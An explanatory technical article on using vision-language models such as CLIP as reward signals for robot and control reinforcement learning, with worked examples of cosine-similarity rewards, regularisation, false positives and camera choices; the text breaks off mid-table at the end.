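# Vision-language models as reward signals for reinforcement learning control tasks

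## What a vision-language reward model does in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, and a number called the reward measures how well each try went. A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that processes images or video together with text. When a VLM is used as a reward model, it receives a camera recording and a written description of the task, and its output becomes the reward. This is appealing because a sentence such as "put the orange in the bowl" takes a few seconds to write, while a conventional reward for the same task requires sensors, code and a lot of tuning.

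### The learning loop

Suppose a robot arm with a gripper faces a table with an orange and a bowl on it. The *state* is everything about the scene that matters for what happens next, including the arm's joint angles and velocities, the positions of the orange and the bowl, and whether the gripper is holding the orange. The arm's controller rarely has access to the full state. It gets an *observation*, here a camera image, and one image can fit several states. If the gripper blocks the view of the orange, the image may look the same whether the fingers have closed on the orange or stopped just short of it. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) calls this perceptual aliasing, and it causes problems for any reward that depends on an image.

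An *action* is one command to the arm. In a pick-and-place example from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, the actions are voltages for the motor at each joint. The reward is +1 for each object the arm picks up and places, minus a small penalty at each time step for jerky motion. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, now usually a neural network. Running it produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions. One attempt from start to end is an *episode*, after which someone resets the scene for the next attempt.

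The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17, so the quicker policy has a slightly higher return. An agent with a low γ gives little weight to distant rewards. At γ = 0.95 and ten steps a second, the horizon is about two seconds. If an arm needs ten seconds to reach the bowl, a reward of 1 at the end is worth about 0.006 at the start.

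The policy moves towards whatever raises the return, and nothing in this loop checks that the reward is the right one. The textbook chapter gives the example of a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, which might learn to capture them even if it loses the game as a result.

### Why people do not simply write the reward

Writing this reward is often easy in a simulator, because the code can read the orange's position. A programmer can reward reducing the orange's distance to the bowl and add a bonus once the orange is inside and the gripper is open. A camera provides only pixels, and no comparable formula can compute the reward from them.

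Engineers have often worked around this with extra hardware. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, give the examples of a motion sensor on a door handle, motion-capture markers on the objects, and scales under everything relevant to the task. Such equipment takes time and money to set up, and it suits rigid objects. Rope or cloth would need sensors on every part, and food is even harder to fit with sensors.

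For some tasks, better sensors would not help much because nobody knows how to compute a suitable reward from their readings. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) mention cleaning a table and scrambling an egg in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A simple reward formula for either task will tend to only approximate what the person wanted, and the policy will then optimise that approximation. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that designing a separate reward for each task takes more work with every task a general-purpose robot takes on.

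People can recognise a clean table without being able to define one, so the obvious alternative is to ask them. How much time this takes depends heavily on the question. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues needed 3 to 5 seconds to say which of two short clips was better. They made several hundred to several thousand comparisons per task, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours. The work took so little time because the team trained a reward model on the answers, so people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The team considered it infeasible for people to directly score all the hundreds or thousands of hours that such a system practises.

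Finer labels take longer to produce. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), a contractor drew reward curves with a mouse, taking about 90 seconds for each 50-step clip. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, timed 12 annotators on 100 robot trajectories. The annotators took 2.6 minutes per minute of video to give numerical progress scores, but only 1.5 minutes to mark just where each subtask ended and where the execution went badly. Reviewers accepted 90% of these markings without revision, compared with 76% of the numerical scores. Scoring 100 hours of robot practice numerically would take a person 260 hours.

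Some projects still involve large labelling efforts. For *Event2Reward* (2026), ten people annotated 8,146 trajectories from a single source. But such labels now go into training a reward model that other tasks can reuse, which spreads the labelling work across tasks. Some tasks still need labels of their own. Cao and colleagues, for example, adapted their model with 15 labelled trajectories for each of five long assembly tasks.

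### Embedding models and generative models

The term VLM covers two quite different kinds of network. An *embedding model* turns an image and a sentence into vectors that can be compared. The best-known is CLIP, from 2021, which has one encoder for images and another for text. It is trained to bring the vectors of an image and its caption closer together and to push those of mismatched pairs apart.

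The usual comparison is *cosine similarity*, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Suppose the sentence "an orange in a bowl" has the vector (3, 4) and a camera frame has (4, 3). Their dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each vector has length 5, so dividing by the product of the lengths gives a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96. A frame with the vector (4, −3) scores 0, because its dot product with the sentence is 12 − 12 = 0. Doubling the first frame's vector to (8, 6) leaves its score at 0.96, since only direction counts. Scores range from −1 to 1. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but the calculation is the same. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) used this similarity directly as the reward. Computing it takes little compute,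 because the sentence needs encoding only once and each new frame needs one pass through the image encoder.

A *generative VLM* answers questions about images or video in text. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024) describes the usual construction, in which a small adaptor between a pretrained vision encoder and a pretrained language model maps image data into the language model's token space. The builder can ask such a model whether the orange is in the bowl, how much of the task is done on a scale of 1 to 5, or which of two attempts went better, and must then convert the answer into a number.

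The same VLM, asked the same question, can produce a noticeably different reward depending on how its answer is converted into one. *VLAW* (2026) gives a generative VLM a 16-frame video of each attempt and asks whether it succeeded. Using the model's plain yes or no accepted too many failed attempts. Accepting an attempt only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these errors on 40 human-labelled trajectories, though that is a small sample and a stricter threshold can also reject real successes.

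### What the builder has to choose

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the general form of a reward model for robots as a function R(o₁, …, o_T; c) → r₁, …, r_T, which maps a series of observations and an instruction c to a series of rewards. Practical systems use various simplified versions of this function.

The model's input may be a single frame. This is fast and works while the robot is moving, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that frames that look alike can mean different things depending on what came before. For example, a gripper holding an orange just above a bowl may be putting it in or taking it out. A video of the attempt shows which, but using video delays the score. If the model needs the complete video, the score arrives only after the episode ends.

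An option between these two is to have the model compare a pair, such as the frames before and after an action, or two whole attempts. According to Zhang and colleagues, models can usually compare more reliably than they can assign an absolute score. However, a comparison gives only an ordering, which the builder must still convert into a number. Adding up many small before-and-after judgements also adds up their errors.

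A zero-shot reward uses the VLM without training it on the task or on robot data, so it needs no labels. Zhang and colleagues regard its score as a rough semantic hint that often needs rescaling or a threshold before it can serve as a reward. Training on robot video can bring the score closer to actual task progress if the data include failures, but the large public collections consist mostly of successful demonstrations.

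The last decision is when to give the reward. A *sparse reward* is zero almost everywhere and positive only when the task is complete. A *dense reward* gives feedback along the way, such as the distance still to cover. In *PixL2R*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2020) explain that a sparse reward is easy to specify but gives the agent nothing to learn from until it reaches the goal by chance, while a dense reward speeds up learning but is harder to design. They compared the two in 39 scenarios with a simulated arm, each with 500,000 steps of practice. A hand-designed dense reward led to significantly more successes than a sparse one in 16 scenarios. They presume the other 23 were either easy enough for the sparse reward or too hard for both.

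A reward at the end of an episode can give partial credit. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a VLM to score complete videos of three simulated manipulation tasks as success or failure, as continuous progress from 0 to 1, or as a progress grade from 1 to 5. They then used each type of score to improve a policy. Policies trained with either progress score did nearly as well as those trained with the simulator's true reward, while those trained with the learned success-or-failure label did clearly worse. The team chose the 1-to-5 grade because people find it easier to apply consistently. The policies had already learned from demonstrations, which probably matters, because a policy that never gets near the relevant objects would get the lowest grade every time and the algorithm couldn't tell better attempts from worse ones.

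### False positives and false negatives

A VLM reward will sometimes be wrong, and the type of error matters a lot. A *false positive reward* is a reward for behaviour that does not do the task. A *false negative reward* is a failure to reward behaviour that does the task, such as putting the orange in the bowl.

Lin and colleagues tested the effects of false negatives and false positives by randomly flipping a share of the rewards for a simulated arm that had to reach a point in space. The agent still learned the task with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as the rate of false positives rose. Their explanation is that an agent that misses some deserved rewards can still learn from the others, perhaps slowly, whereas an undeserved reward encourages it to return to the wrong place.

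Dense rewards make this worse because the return adds up the errors from every step. Suppose an episode ends with a reward of 1 when the orange lands in the bowl, or after 100 steps if it never does, and the model mistakenly gives 0.1 for every step in which an empty gripper hovers over the bowl. At γ = 0.99, finishing the task in 15 steps gives a return of 0.86, while hovering for all 100 steps gives about 6.3, so a good learning algorithm will learn to hover.

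Reaching for a point is a very simple task, but *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports the same asymmetry for agents that follow written instructions. Agents that received some false positive rewards did worse than an agent that got no reward for following instructions, which amounts to a false negative every time.

Such errors are not rare in current models. Tian and colleagues tested three recent reward models on a robot that was supposed to lift a lid off a bowl and set it down without hitting the bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models predicted high rewards.

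### From language rewards to robot reward models

Researchers computed rewards from pixels and a sentence before today's vision-language models existed. In 2020 Goyal and colleagues trained a network on videos of a simulated arm and 520 descriptions from crowd workers to estimate how well a trajectory matched a description, and added that estimate to the ordinary reward. By 2023 a pretrained CLIP model could provide a reward without that training step. Rocamonde and colleagues used one to teach a simulated humanoid to kneel from the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling". In the same year Du and colleagues fine-tuned Flamingo, a generative VLM, to judge from a video whether a task had been accomplished. From 2024 other methods used generative VLMs without such fine-tuning. RL-VLM-F had one compare pairs of images and then trained a reward model on its preferences, while GVL had one estimate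 task completion for the frames of a video in shuffled order. In 2025 and 2026 researchers turned to reward models trained on robot video, among them ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine, RoboReward and Robometer. Robometer's dataset contains more than a million trajectories, including failed attempts. A November 2026 survey by Liang and colleagues covers 114 methods. These methods' outputs are all called rewards, but they estimate different things: whether the task is done, how far along it is, which of two attempts is better, or the return that the robot can still expect.

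## Scoring a single frame against a sentence

The simplest VLM reward scores each camera frame on its own, by how closely it matches a sentence describing the goal. Rocamonde and colleagues used this score alone, and several later teams built on their method or used it as a baseline.

### From frame to reward

Suppose the task is to make a simulated humanoid kneel. Training runs as follows:

1. CLIP's text encoder turns the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling" into a vector, once for the whole run.
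2. The policy moves the humanoid, and the program stores each step (the state, the action and the next state) without a reward.
3. When enough steps have accumulated, CLIP's image encoder turns the rendered frames into vectors, and the program computes the cosine similarity of each with the sentence's vector.
4. The program attaches that number to the step as its reward and moves the step into the *replay buffer*, a store of past experience.
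5. The learning algorithm draws steps from the replay buffer to update the policy, and the loop returns to step 2.

In symbols, the reward for a state s is

R(s) = cos(CLIP_L(l), CLIP_I(ψ(s)))

where l is the task sentence, ψ(s) is the image of the state, and CLIP_L and CLIP_I are the text and image encoders.

The learning algorithm stays the same. Rocamonde and colleagues used standard algorithms, Deep Q-Network for a task with a few discrete actions and Soft Actor-Critic for tasks with continuous actions. Both can learn from old experience, so a short delay in the rewards does no harm.

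The images serve only to compute the reward. Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* that the policies in this line of work still read the simulator's underlying state. The policy therefore has better information than the reward model, and a real robot would have to get it from somewhere else.

Since the return adds up the frame scores, the agent does best by reaching a high-scoring pose quickly and holding it. This suits kneeling much better than running, because no single frame of a run captures the goal.

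### Goal-baseline regularisation

A frame's vector reflects much more than the robot's pose, so an irrelevant change in the frame can raise or lower the similarity. Rocamonde and colleagues proposed an optional remedy called *goal-baseline regularisation*. It uses a second sentence, the baseline, which describes the scene without the goal. For kneeling, the baseline is "a humanoid robot". The difference between the two sentences' vectors should then represent kneeling and little else.

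Let g, b and s be the vectors of the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the frame, each scaled to length 1, and let L be the line through the points b and g. Projecting s onto L means replacing it with the nearest point on the line. This discards everything about the frame that does not lie along the direction from baseline to goal. A strength α between 0 and 1 sets how far s moves towards its projection, and the reward depends on how close the result is to the goal:

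R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α proj_L(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²

At α = 0 the projection term disappears and the reward is 1 − ½‖s − g‖². Because both vectors have length 1, ‖s − g‖² equals 2 − 2(s · g), so the reward is s · g, their cosine similarity. At α = 1 only the frame's position along the line affects the reward.

For a two-dimensional example, let the baseline be b = (1, 0) and the goal g = (0, 1). The line L then consists of all points whose coordinates add up to 1. Take two frames, A = (0.6, 0.8) and B = (−0.8, −0.6). They point in opposite directions, more or less, but the nearest point on L is (0.4, 0.6) for both, which is 60% of the way from baseline to goal. With α = 0.5, frame A moves halfway to that point and lands on (0.5, 0.7). Its squared distance from the goal is 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.34, which gives a reward of 1 − 0.17 = 0.83. The other values follow in the same way:

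| Frame | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| B | −0.60 | 0.48 | 0.84 |

If frames A and B show the same pose against different backgrounds, their rewards should converge. But if the robot in B has fallen over in a way that neither the goal nor the baseline sentence covers, full regularisation keeps the fall from affecting the reward. Rocamonde and colleagues could not be sure that the direction from baseline to goal captured everything relevant, so they left the regularisation strength, α, tunable. Most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1.

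### CartPole and MountainCar

The first tests used two standard control problems. In CartPole a cart has to balance a pole, and the sentence was "pole vertically upright on top of the cart". In MountainCar a car has to climb a hill to a flag. Both have a true reward to check the result against.

Rocamonde and colleagues first removed the rules that end an episode early. In ordinary CartPole the episode stops when the pole falls, so an agent given any positive reward, even a constant one, would learn to balance the pole to keep collecting it. Its success would therefore not be evidence that CLIP provides a useful reward.

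They also plotted the CLIP reward against the angle of the pole and the position of the car. For CartPole, the reward peaked when the pole was upright, and regularisation made little difference. For MountainCar, the peak was in roughly the right place, but the reward leading up to it was so uneven that an agent could hardly follow it to the peak, and agents trained on it failed.

The standard MountainCar image is a plain drawing. When the team rendered the car and the mountain with realistic textures and added regularisation, the reward rose towards the flag, roughly following the shape of the hill. With the textures, agents succeeded every time at most values of α, as they did in CartPole. The team attributes this to realistic images being closer to the ones CLIP was trained on.

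Training on CartPole can also fail to converge, as it did when Koussios and colleagues tried it in 2026 with an off-the-shelf CLIP model of 86 million parameters. They used a different simulator and learning algorithm, so the model's size may not be the only reason.

Their remedy fine-tunes a small add-on to the image encoder, about 0.2% of the model's parameters, while the policy trains, without using true rewards. A frame and its mirror image show the pole equally far from upright, so the fine-tuning pushes their scores together. It also pushes the scores of a frame and its upside-down copy apart, because otherwise the model could learn to give every frame the same score. With this addition, the agent learned to balance the pole using rewards from the same small model.

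In the team's main comparison, on four tasks, the method also led to faster learning than goal-baseline regularisation. The team had already partly trained the CLIP models in those runs on the true reward, so the results show that the method can improve a usable reward, not how well CLIP works without that training. Someone also has to work out for each task which changes to the image should not affect the score. MountainCar has no such symmetry, so the team had to use a different rule there, which ties changes in reward to changes in the car's state.

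### Eight poses for a humanoid

In their main experiment, Rocamonde and colleagues trained agents to make a simulated humanoid take various poses. Only standing up had an existing reward formula. Each agent trained for 10 million steps in episodes of 100 steps, with plain cosine similarity as the reward. For each task, the team used the first sentence it tried.

| Sentence | Success rate |
|---|---|
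| "a humanoid robot kneeling" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up, with both arms raised" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up with hands on hips" | 64% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up on one leg" | 0% |
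| "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" | 0% |

The three failures probably have two different causes. A humanoid with its hands on its hips or its arms crossed looks much like one that is just standing, and the team suspects that CLIP cannot detect such small differences in posture. Standing on one leg may be impossible in this simulator whatever the reward, because the humanoid has round feet. Further tuning of the sentences and training settings did not help much with any of the three. Regularisation with α = 0.2 gave about the same results as no regularisation, and higher values made them worse.

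These results depended on changes to the rendered image. With the simulator's standard colours and camera, the agent trained to kneel succeeded in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours for the robot and background raised this to 91%. Then replacing the camera that moves with the robot with a fixed one, angled slightly downwards, raised it to 100%. The team did not try the new camera with the old colours, so it is unclear how much the camera alone would have helped.

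Results also depended on the size of the model. Rocamonde and colleagues trained agents to kneel using rewards from four CLIP models. The largest, ViT-bigG-14, produced a 100% success rate, and the other three produced 0%. Yet the models' agreement with human labels, measured by EPIC distance, improved smoothly with size. A somewhat better reward can thus turn complete failure into complete success, and it was hard to predict from the smooth curve at what size this would happen. Regularisation improved the agreement at every size, but most for the smaller models.

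To get the 100% figures, the team trained with four random seeds for each task and kept the single checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward. One of the authors then watched 100 attempts by that policy and counted an attempt as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the timesteps. Some allowance is reasonable, since the humanoid needs time to get into position, but a policy could spend nearly half of every episode doing something else and still score 100%. The rater also knew what result the team hoped for. Choosing the checkpoint by CLIP reward is fair in that it requires no human labels and anyone using the method could do the same, but it means that 100% describes the best policy from four runs, not how often a run succeeds.

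The team called its protocol basic and possibly biased, and published videos of the agents. Koussios and colleagues later left the humanoid poses out of their tests because, without a true reward, they would have had to rely on human judgement.

In *MVR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the method on another simulated humanoid, in a benchmark with a maximum return of 1,000 per episode. They added the CLIP score to the benchmark's own reward and compared the result with the same learning algorithm without CLIP. With CLIP, the average return rose from 577 to 729 for standing and from 257 to 654 for a balancing task, but fell from 648 to 15 for running and from 822 to 294 for sitting on a chair. The sitting result shows that the method can fail even when the goal is stationary.

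These averages come from three seeds, and some results vary widely between seeds. Luo and colleagues used ViT-H-14, one of the three CLIP models that failed to teach kneeling, and fitted a second model to its scores to avoid rendering every step. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how the largest CLIP model would perform, but they show that adding a CLIP score to a working reward can ruin it.

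### Comparing the goal with alternatives

A cosine similarity has no natural point at which it means "done". If a frame scores 0.30, nothing in that number indicates whether the robot has reached the goal. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, dealt with this by comparing the frame with several sentences, one for the goal and others for different tasks in the same environment. A *softmax* turns the similarities into a probability for the goal sentence:

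p = exp(sim(frame, goal)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(frame, sentence)/τ)

The sum runs over all the sentences, including the goal. The temperature τ controls how much a small difference counts. The reward is 1 if p exceeds a threshold β, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the goal sentence scores 0.30 and two alternatives score 0.25 and 0.20. With τ = 0.05, p is 1/(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻²) = 0.67. With τ = 0.01, p is 0.99. If the reward threshold is 0.8, the agent is rewarded only in the second case, although the image and sentences are the same in both.

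The comparison cancels anything that shifts the similarity of every sentence equally. If a change of lighting raises every similarity by 0.05, p does not change, whereas a plain cosine reward would rise by 0.05 without any progress on the task. The threshold then turns small differences into a clear decision but gives no credit for partial progress.

In the experiments, the episode also ended as soon as the agent received a reward, which limits the damage from false positives because the agent can collect only one per episode. The team drew the alternative sentences at random from the list of tasks and kept them fixed so that the same frame always earned the same reward. The method needs such a list, and it has the usual drawback of a sparse reward.

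Baumli and colleagues trained agents from scratch in a simulated house, where the task was to find, lift or move objects, and on an emulated Android phone, where the task was to open a named app. The agents received only the CLIP reward, while the team recorded the true reward for comparison. Both rose together during training, although the true reward stayed lower because CLIP made mistakes. Within the available training time, the team never observed the true reward falling while the CLIP reward kept rising.

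Larger models did better here as well. The team compared CLIP models of 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters on recorded attempts from the simulated house. For each model, it varied β and measured precision, the share of rewards given for actual successes, and recall, the share of successes that were rewarded. The larger models achieved better combinations of precision and recall, and agents trained with them achieved higher true returns on tasks they had not practised. When choosing β, it is probably better to favour precision, because false positives do much more harm than false negatives.

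*VLM-RL* (2024) uses a simpler comparison for simulated driving, where "drive safely" has no single goal state. It rewards the agent with half the frame's similarity to "the road is clear with no car accidents" minus half its similarity to "two cars have collided with each other on the road".

The resulting scores lie so close together that the method rescales the range from −0.03 to 0 so that it runs from 0 to 1. A raw score of −0.012, for instance, becomes 0.6. The limits came from trial and error, so a different camera or different sentences would probably need new ones. The CLIP score only sets a target speed, and ordinary sensor readings measure how well the car keeps to its lane.

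Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, subtract the similarity to the first frame of the episode instead of the similarity to a second sentence:

Φ = 0.7 × sim(frame, goal) − 0.3 × sim(frame, first frame)

This needs no extra wording and favours frames that look different from the first frame, but a robot can also make the scene look different by knocking something over.

The team checked the score on 24 frames from six successful simulated episodes. It increased noticeably in 13 of 18 transitions between task stages, and between the first and last frame in all six episodes, but it rose at every stage in only two. The team did not include a version without the subtraction in this check, so we can't tell from it how much the first frame contributed. In training, the team added the score to a hand-designed reward.

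### Choosing the sentence

The sentence should describe what the finished task looks like. Baumli and colleagues tried four templates for the phone tasks, from "Open [TASK]" to "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android", and the more descriptive ones led to better agents. They suspect this is because CLIP learned from image captions, which describe pictures and rarely give commands.

Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues had a generative VLM describe each frame, then compared its description with the goal, and found another problem with commands. Given a command such as "Open the drawer by pulling the handle", the model repeated the goal's wording in its description before the robot had done anything, which inflated the score. They replaced the command with "The cabinet drawer is fully open".

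Sometimes it is easier to change the task. Koussios and colleagues took a benchmark in which a robot hand turns a cube to match a target orientation, and replaced the target with "only the pink side of the cube is visible", which can be checked from one image.

If the plain score responds to irrelevant parts of the scene, a baseline sentence is an easy thing to try, especially with a small model. The evidence favours a moderate α, but there is no evidence that regularisation helps when CLIP cannot distinguish the target pose from standing.

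### Choosing the camera and the rendering

The camera has to show whatever separates success from failure. Rocamonde and colleagues replaced the moving camera in the standard humanoid simulator because it made some poses impossible to judge. Luo and colleagues compared four viewpoints using a video score and found that the best one depended on the task. For a difficult sitting task, the average return was 724 with one side view and 452 with the view from 180 degrees, presumably because the distance between the robot and the chair is easier to judge from the side.

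Current VLMs are particularly weak at perceiving depth, so when Koussios and colleagues had a robot arm reach for a target, they placed the camera directly above its hand and ignored differences in height.

A pose can look right from one camera angle but badly wrong from another. In *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models*, Cachet, Dance and Sigaud (2024) averaged a humanoid's similarity score over multiple views and found that this ruled out such poses. For example, if a pose scores 0.34 from the front and 0.18 from the side, its average of 0.26 ranks it below a pose that scores 0.28 from both.

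They first searched for a high-scoring pose and then had a separately trained policy move the humanoid into it, because VLM scores fluctuate a lot between similar poses. On 205 of 256 tasks, this method achieved higher returns than otherwise equivalent agents trained directly on VLM scores.

The relevant object must also be large enough in the picture. The CLIP model used by Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues splits images of 224 × 224 pixels into patches of 32 × 32. In one task, a peg about 2 cm long covered roughly 7 pixels, so it fitted inside a single patch, and the score barely changed as the peg went into its hole. Moving the camera closer, cropping the image or using a model with smaller patches would spread the peg across more patches.

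The choice of camera still matters for newer generative VLMs. In *ENACT* (2025), which tests how well VLMs reason about first-person interaction in a simulator, unnatural camera settings significantly affected GPT-5 mini and changed the accuracy of the 241-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 by more than five percentage points.

In rendering, realistic colours and textures made the largest difference in both environments where Rocamonde and colleagues tried them. This matters mainly for simulators, since a real camera already supplies realistic images. One can easily check the effect before training by rendering a series of states that lead towards the goal and plotting their scores, which should rise along the way and peak at the end. For the plain version of MountainCar, one could have predicted the failure from such a plot.

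## Why frame scores can fail to separate success from failure

Training on a frame score can produce an agent that fails, even when the score rises towards the goal and peaks there. This can happen for three reasons. The image may lack the information that distinguishes success from failure. The model may score a near miss almost as high as the goal. A failed attempt may also earn a higher return than a successful one when the scores are summed over an episode, even if the model ranks every frame correctly. Each cause needs its own remedy, since a better model cannot recover information the camera missed, and improving the camera does not change how the scores are summed.

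### What a single image leaves out

One image can match several states, as when the gripper hides the orange. If the task is to press a button and then return to the starting position, the last frame of a successful attempt may look just like the first.

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, give the example of a robot that puts an object in a drawer. Its hand looks the same when it reaches for the drawer, four steps before the end, as when it withdraws, one step before the end. A model that estimates the remaining steps from one image may settle on the average, 2.5, for both. If it gets all the other frames right, its estimates are as follows:

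| Frame | 1 | 2 (reaching) | 3 | 4 | 5 (withdrawing) | 6 (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True steps left | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Estimated steps left | 5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |

The estimate goes up from frame 2 to 3 and again from frame 4 to 5, so the robot appears to move away from the goal twice even though it is doing everything right. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the model several recent frames, which would help here if the model's score depends on their order.

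Showing the frame to a person can often reveal whether it lacks the information needed to tell success from failure. If the person cannot tell them apart either, the camera or the input has to change. Otherwise, the problem is in the model.

### Near misses that score almost as high as the goal

*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found failures of this second kind in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The paper first plotted scores from LIV, an embedding model designed for robot learning, over the course of an expert's attempt to press a button. The scores reflected some aspects of the task but followed actual progress only loosely.

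Fu and colleagues then looked at what agents learned from such scores. In a window-closing task, the gripper moved close to the window but never touched the handle. In a door-opening task, it went to roughly where it would have been after opening the door, again without touching the handle. The door was still visibly closed, so the image contained the information needed to recognize the failure, but the score presumably depended more on the gripper's position than on the door's. Fu and colleagues attribute such errors mainly to differences between the simulator's images and those in the model's training data.

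*MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) embedded images of five Meta-World tasks from three camera angles and found that the vectors clustered by camera angle rather than by task. When the images were compared with the five instructions, the matching pairs were barely distinguishable from the mismatched ones. Embeddings that hardly distinguish a door task from a drawer task are unlikely to distinguish an open door from one that is not quite open.

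How well a score separates success from failure also depends on how one measures the separation. *SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of scoring 700 successful and 300 failed attempts. All three measured similarity to successful attempts rather than to a sentence. The first compared pixels and relied on the final frame. The second used ImageBind, a general-purpose embedding model. The third encoded the whole trajectory with a model trained on video.

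The average scores of successes and failures differed by 2.1 times the scores' spread for pixels, 18.1 times for ImageBind and 188.8 times for the video encoder. But on Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how little two distributions overlap, the pixel score (0.55) was close to the video encoder's (0.57) and higher than ImageBind's (0.41). The team had also hand-picked the attempts, choosing successes that progressed steadily.

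In training, policies learned slowly with the pixel reward, levelled off at around 85% success with ImageBind, and did best with the video encoder. The video encoder differed from the others in its training data and in its use of the whole trajectory, so it is unclear which difference mattered more.

Large general-purpose models still have this problem. Lee and colleagues tested 22 VLMs on videos of real robots and found that even frontier models were much less accurate on some robots and scenes than on others.

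### How adding up scores can reverse the ranking

Suppose a robot has to put an orange in a bowl. A frame scores 0.25 while the robot is approaching, 0.28 when it holds the orange just beside the bowl, and 0.31 when the orange is inside. These scores rank the three stages correctly. An episode ends when the robot succeeds or after 200 steps, whichever comes first.

| Attempt | Calculation | Return |
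|---|---|---|
| Success at step 50 | 49 × 0.25 + 0.31 | 12.56 |
| Failure that hovers beside the bowl | 50 × 0.25 + 150 × 0.28 | 54.50 |

The failed attempt receives more than four times as much total reward as the successful one, because the rewards stop on success. Discounting narrows the difference but does not remove it. At γ = 0.99, the return is 9.9 for the successful attempt and 23.1 for the failed one.

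The result would be different if every episode lasted 200 steps. A robot that left the orange in the bowl would then collect 0.31 per step for the remaining 150 steps, bringing its return to 59.06. The humanoid agents of Rocamonde and colleagues benefited from such fixed-length episodes.

The ranking also depends on where zero is set. Subtracting 0.30 from every score gives the success a return of −2.44 and the failure −5.50, which is the right order. Subtracting only 0.20 gives 2.56 and 14.50, which is the wrong order again. Making nearly every step negative can also create a new problem: if knocking over the bowl ends the episode, the agent may learn to do that quickly to avoid further penalties. Rewarding the change in score would also stop the agent from earning anything by hovering.

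According to Zhou and colleagues, irrelevant actions often receive small positive scores, and agents can accumulate these instead of making progress. Their remedy passes each score through a soft threshold:

r = σ(κ(score − θ))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The threshold θ is a quantile of the scores from the first 10,000 steps of training, and κ controls how sharply the reward rises around it. When the team removed this step, agents learned to open a door more slowly, and their performance on a button task collapsed during training.

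The threshold has to be steep enough to separate scores that are close together. In the orange example, take θ = 0.295, halfway between the scores for hovering and success. With κ = 100, each hovering step earns 0.18, so the failure has a return of 27.9 and the success only 1.4. With κ = 1,000, hovering earns almost nothing and the success has a return of about 1. If θ were 0.27 instead, a steeper threshold would increase the failure's return, because every hovering step would earn close to the full reward.

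### Written instructions in three games

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, the most detailed study of these failures, trained agents in three games with rare rewards: *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game full of ladders, keys and locked doors; a Minigrid task in which an agent has to walk through a grid of rooms and touch objects in the right order; and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. The agents worked through a list of expert instructions one at a time and received a VLM reward in addition to the game's own.

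The team tested two reward models based on cosine similarity. One, adapted from the PixL2R method of Goyal and colleagues, compared the instruction with only the latest frame. The other, called ELLM-, compared the instruction with the changes over a stretch of the agent's trajectory. The team fine-tuned the CLIP models on expert play, using 80,000 examples for Minigrid and Crafter and about 300 for *Montezuma's Revenge*.

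To find out what affected the scores, the team took matching trajectories and instructions and altered one or the other. They reversed the frames or changed the instruction to tell the agent not to do the task. They also joined two pairs into one, then swapped the two halves of either the trajectory or the instruction, or removed one half. Order can matter for safety, since an agent told to turn off a machine and then repair it may get hurt if it does the repair first.

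The altered pairs still received high scores in all three games, even though the team had used similar pairs as negative examples in fine-tuning. Some of these scores are defensible. If the agent does two tasks and the shortened instruction mentions only one, the agent has arguably followed it. But a high score is an error when the instruction prohibits what the agent did.

The team then compared agents trained with these rewards to agents trained with DEIR, an exploration reward given for reaching unfamiliar observations, regardless of the instructions. The scores below combine the subtask success rates for each game, and higher is better.

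| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter | Average difference from DEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 | −28% |
| DEIR (exploration) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 | – |
| PixL2R (latest frame) | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 | −49% |
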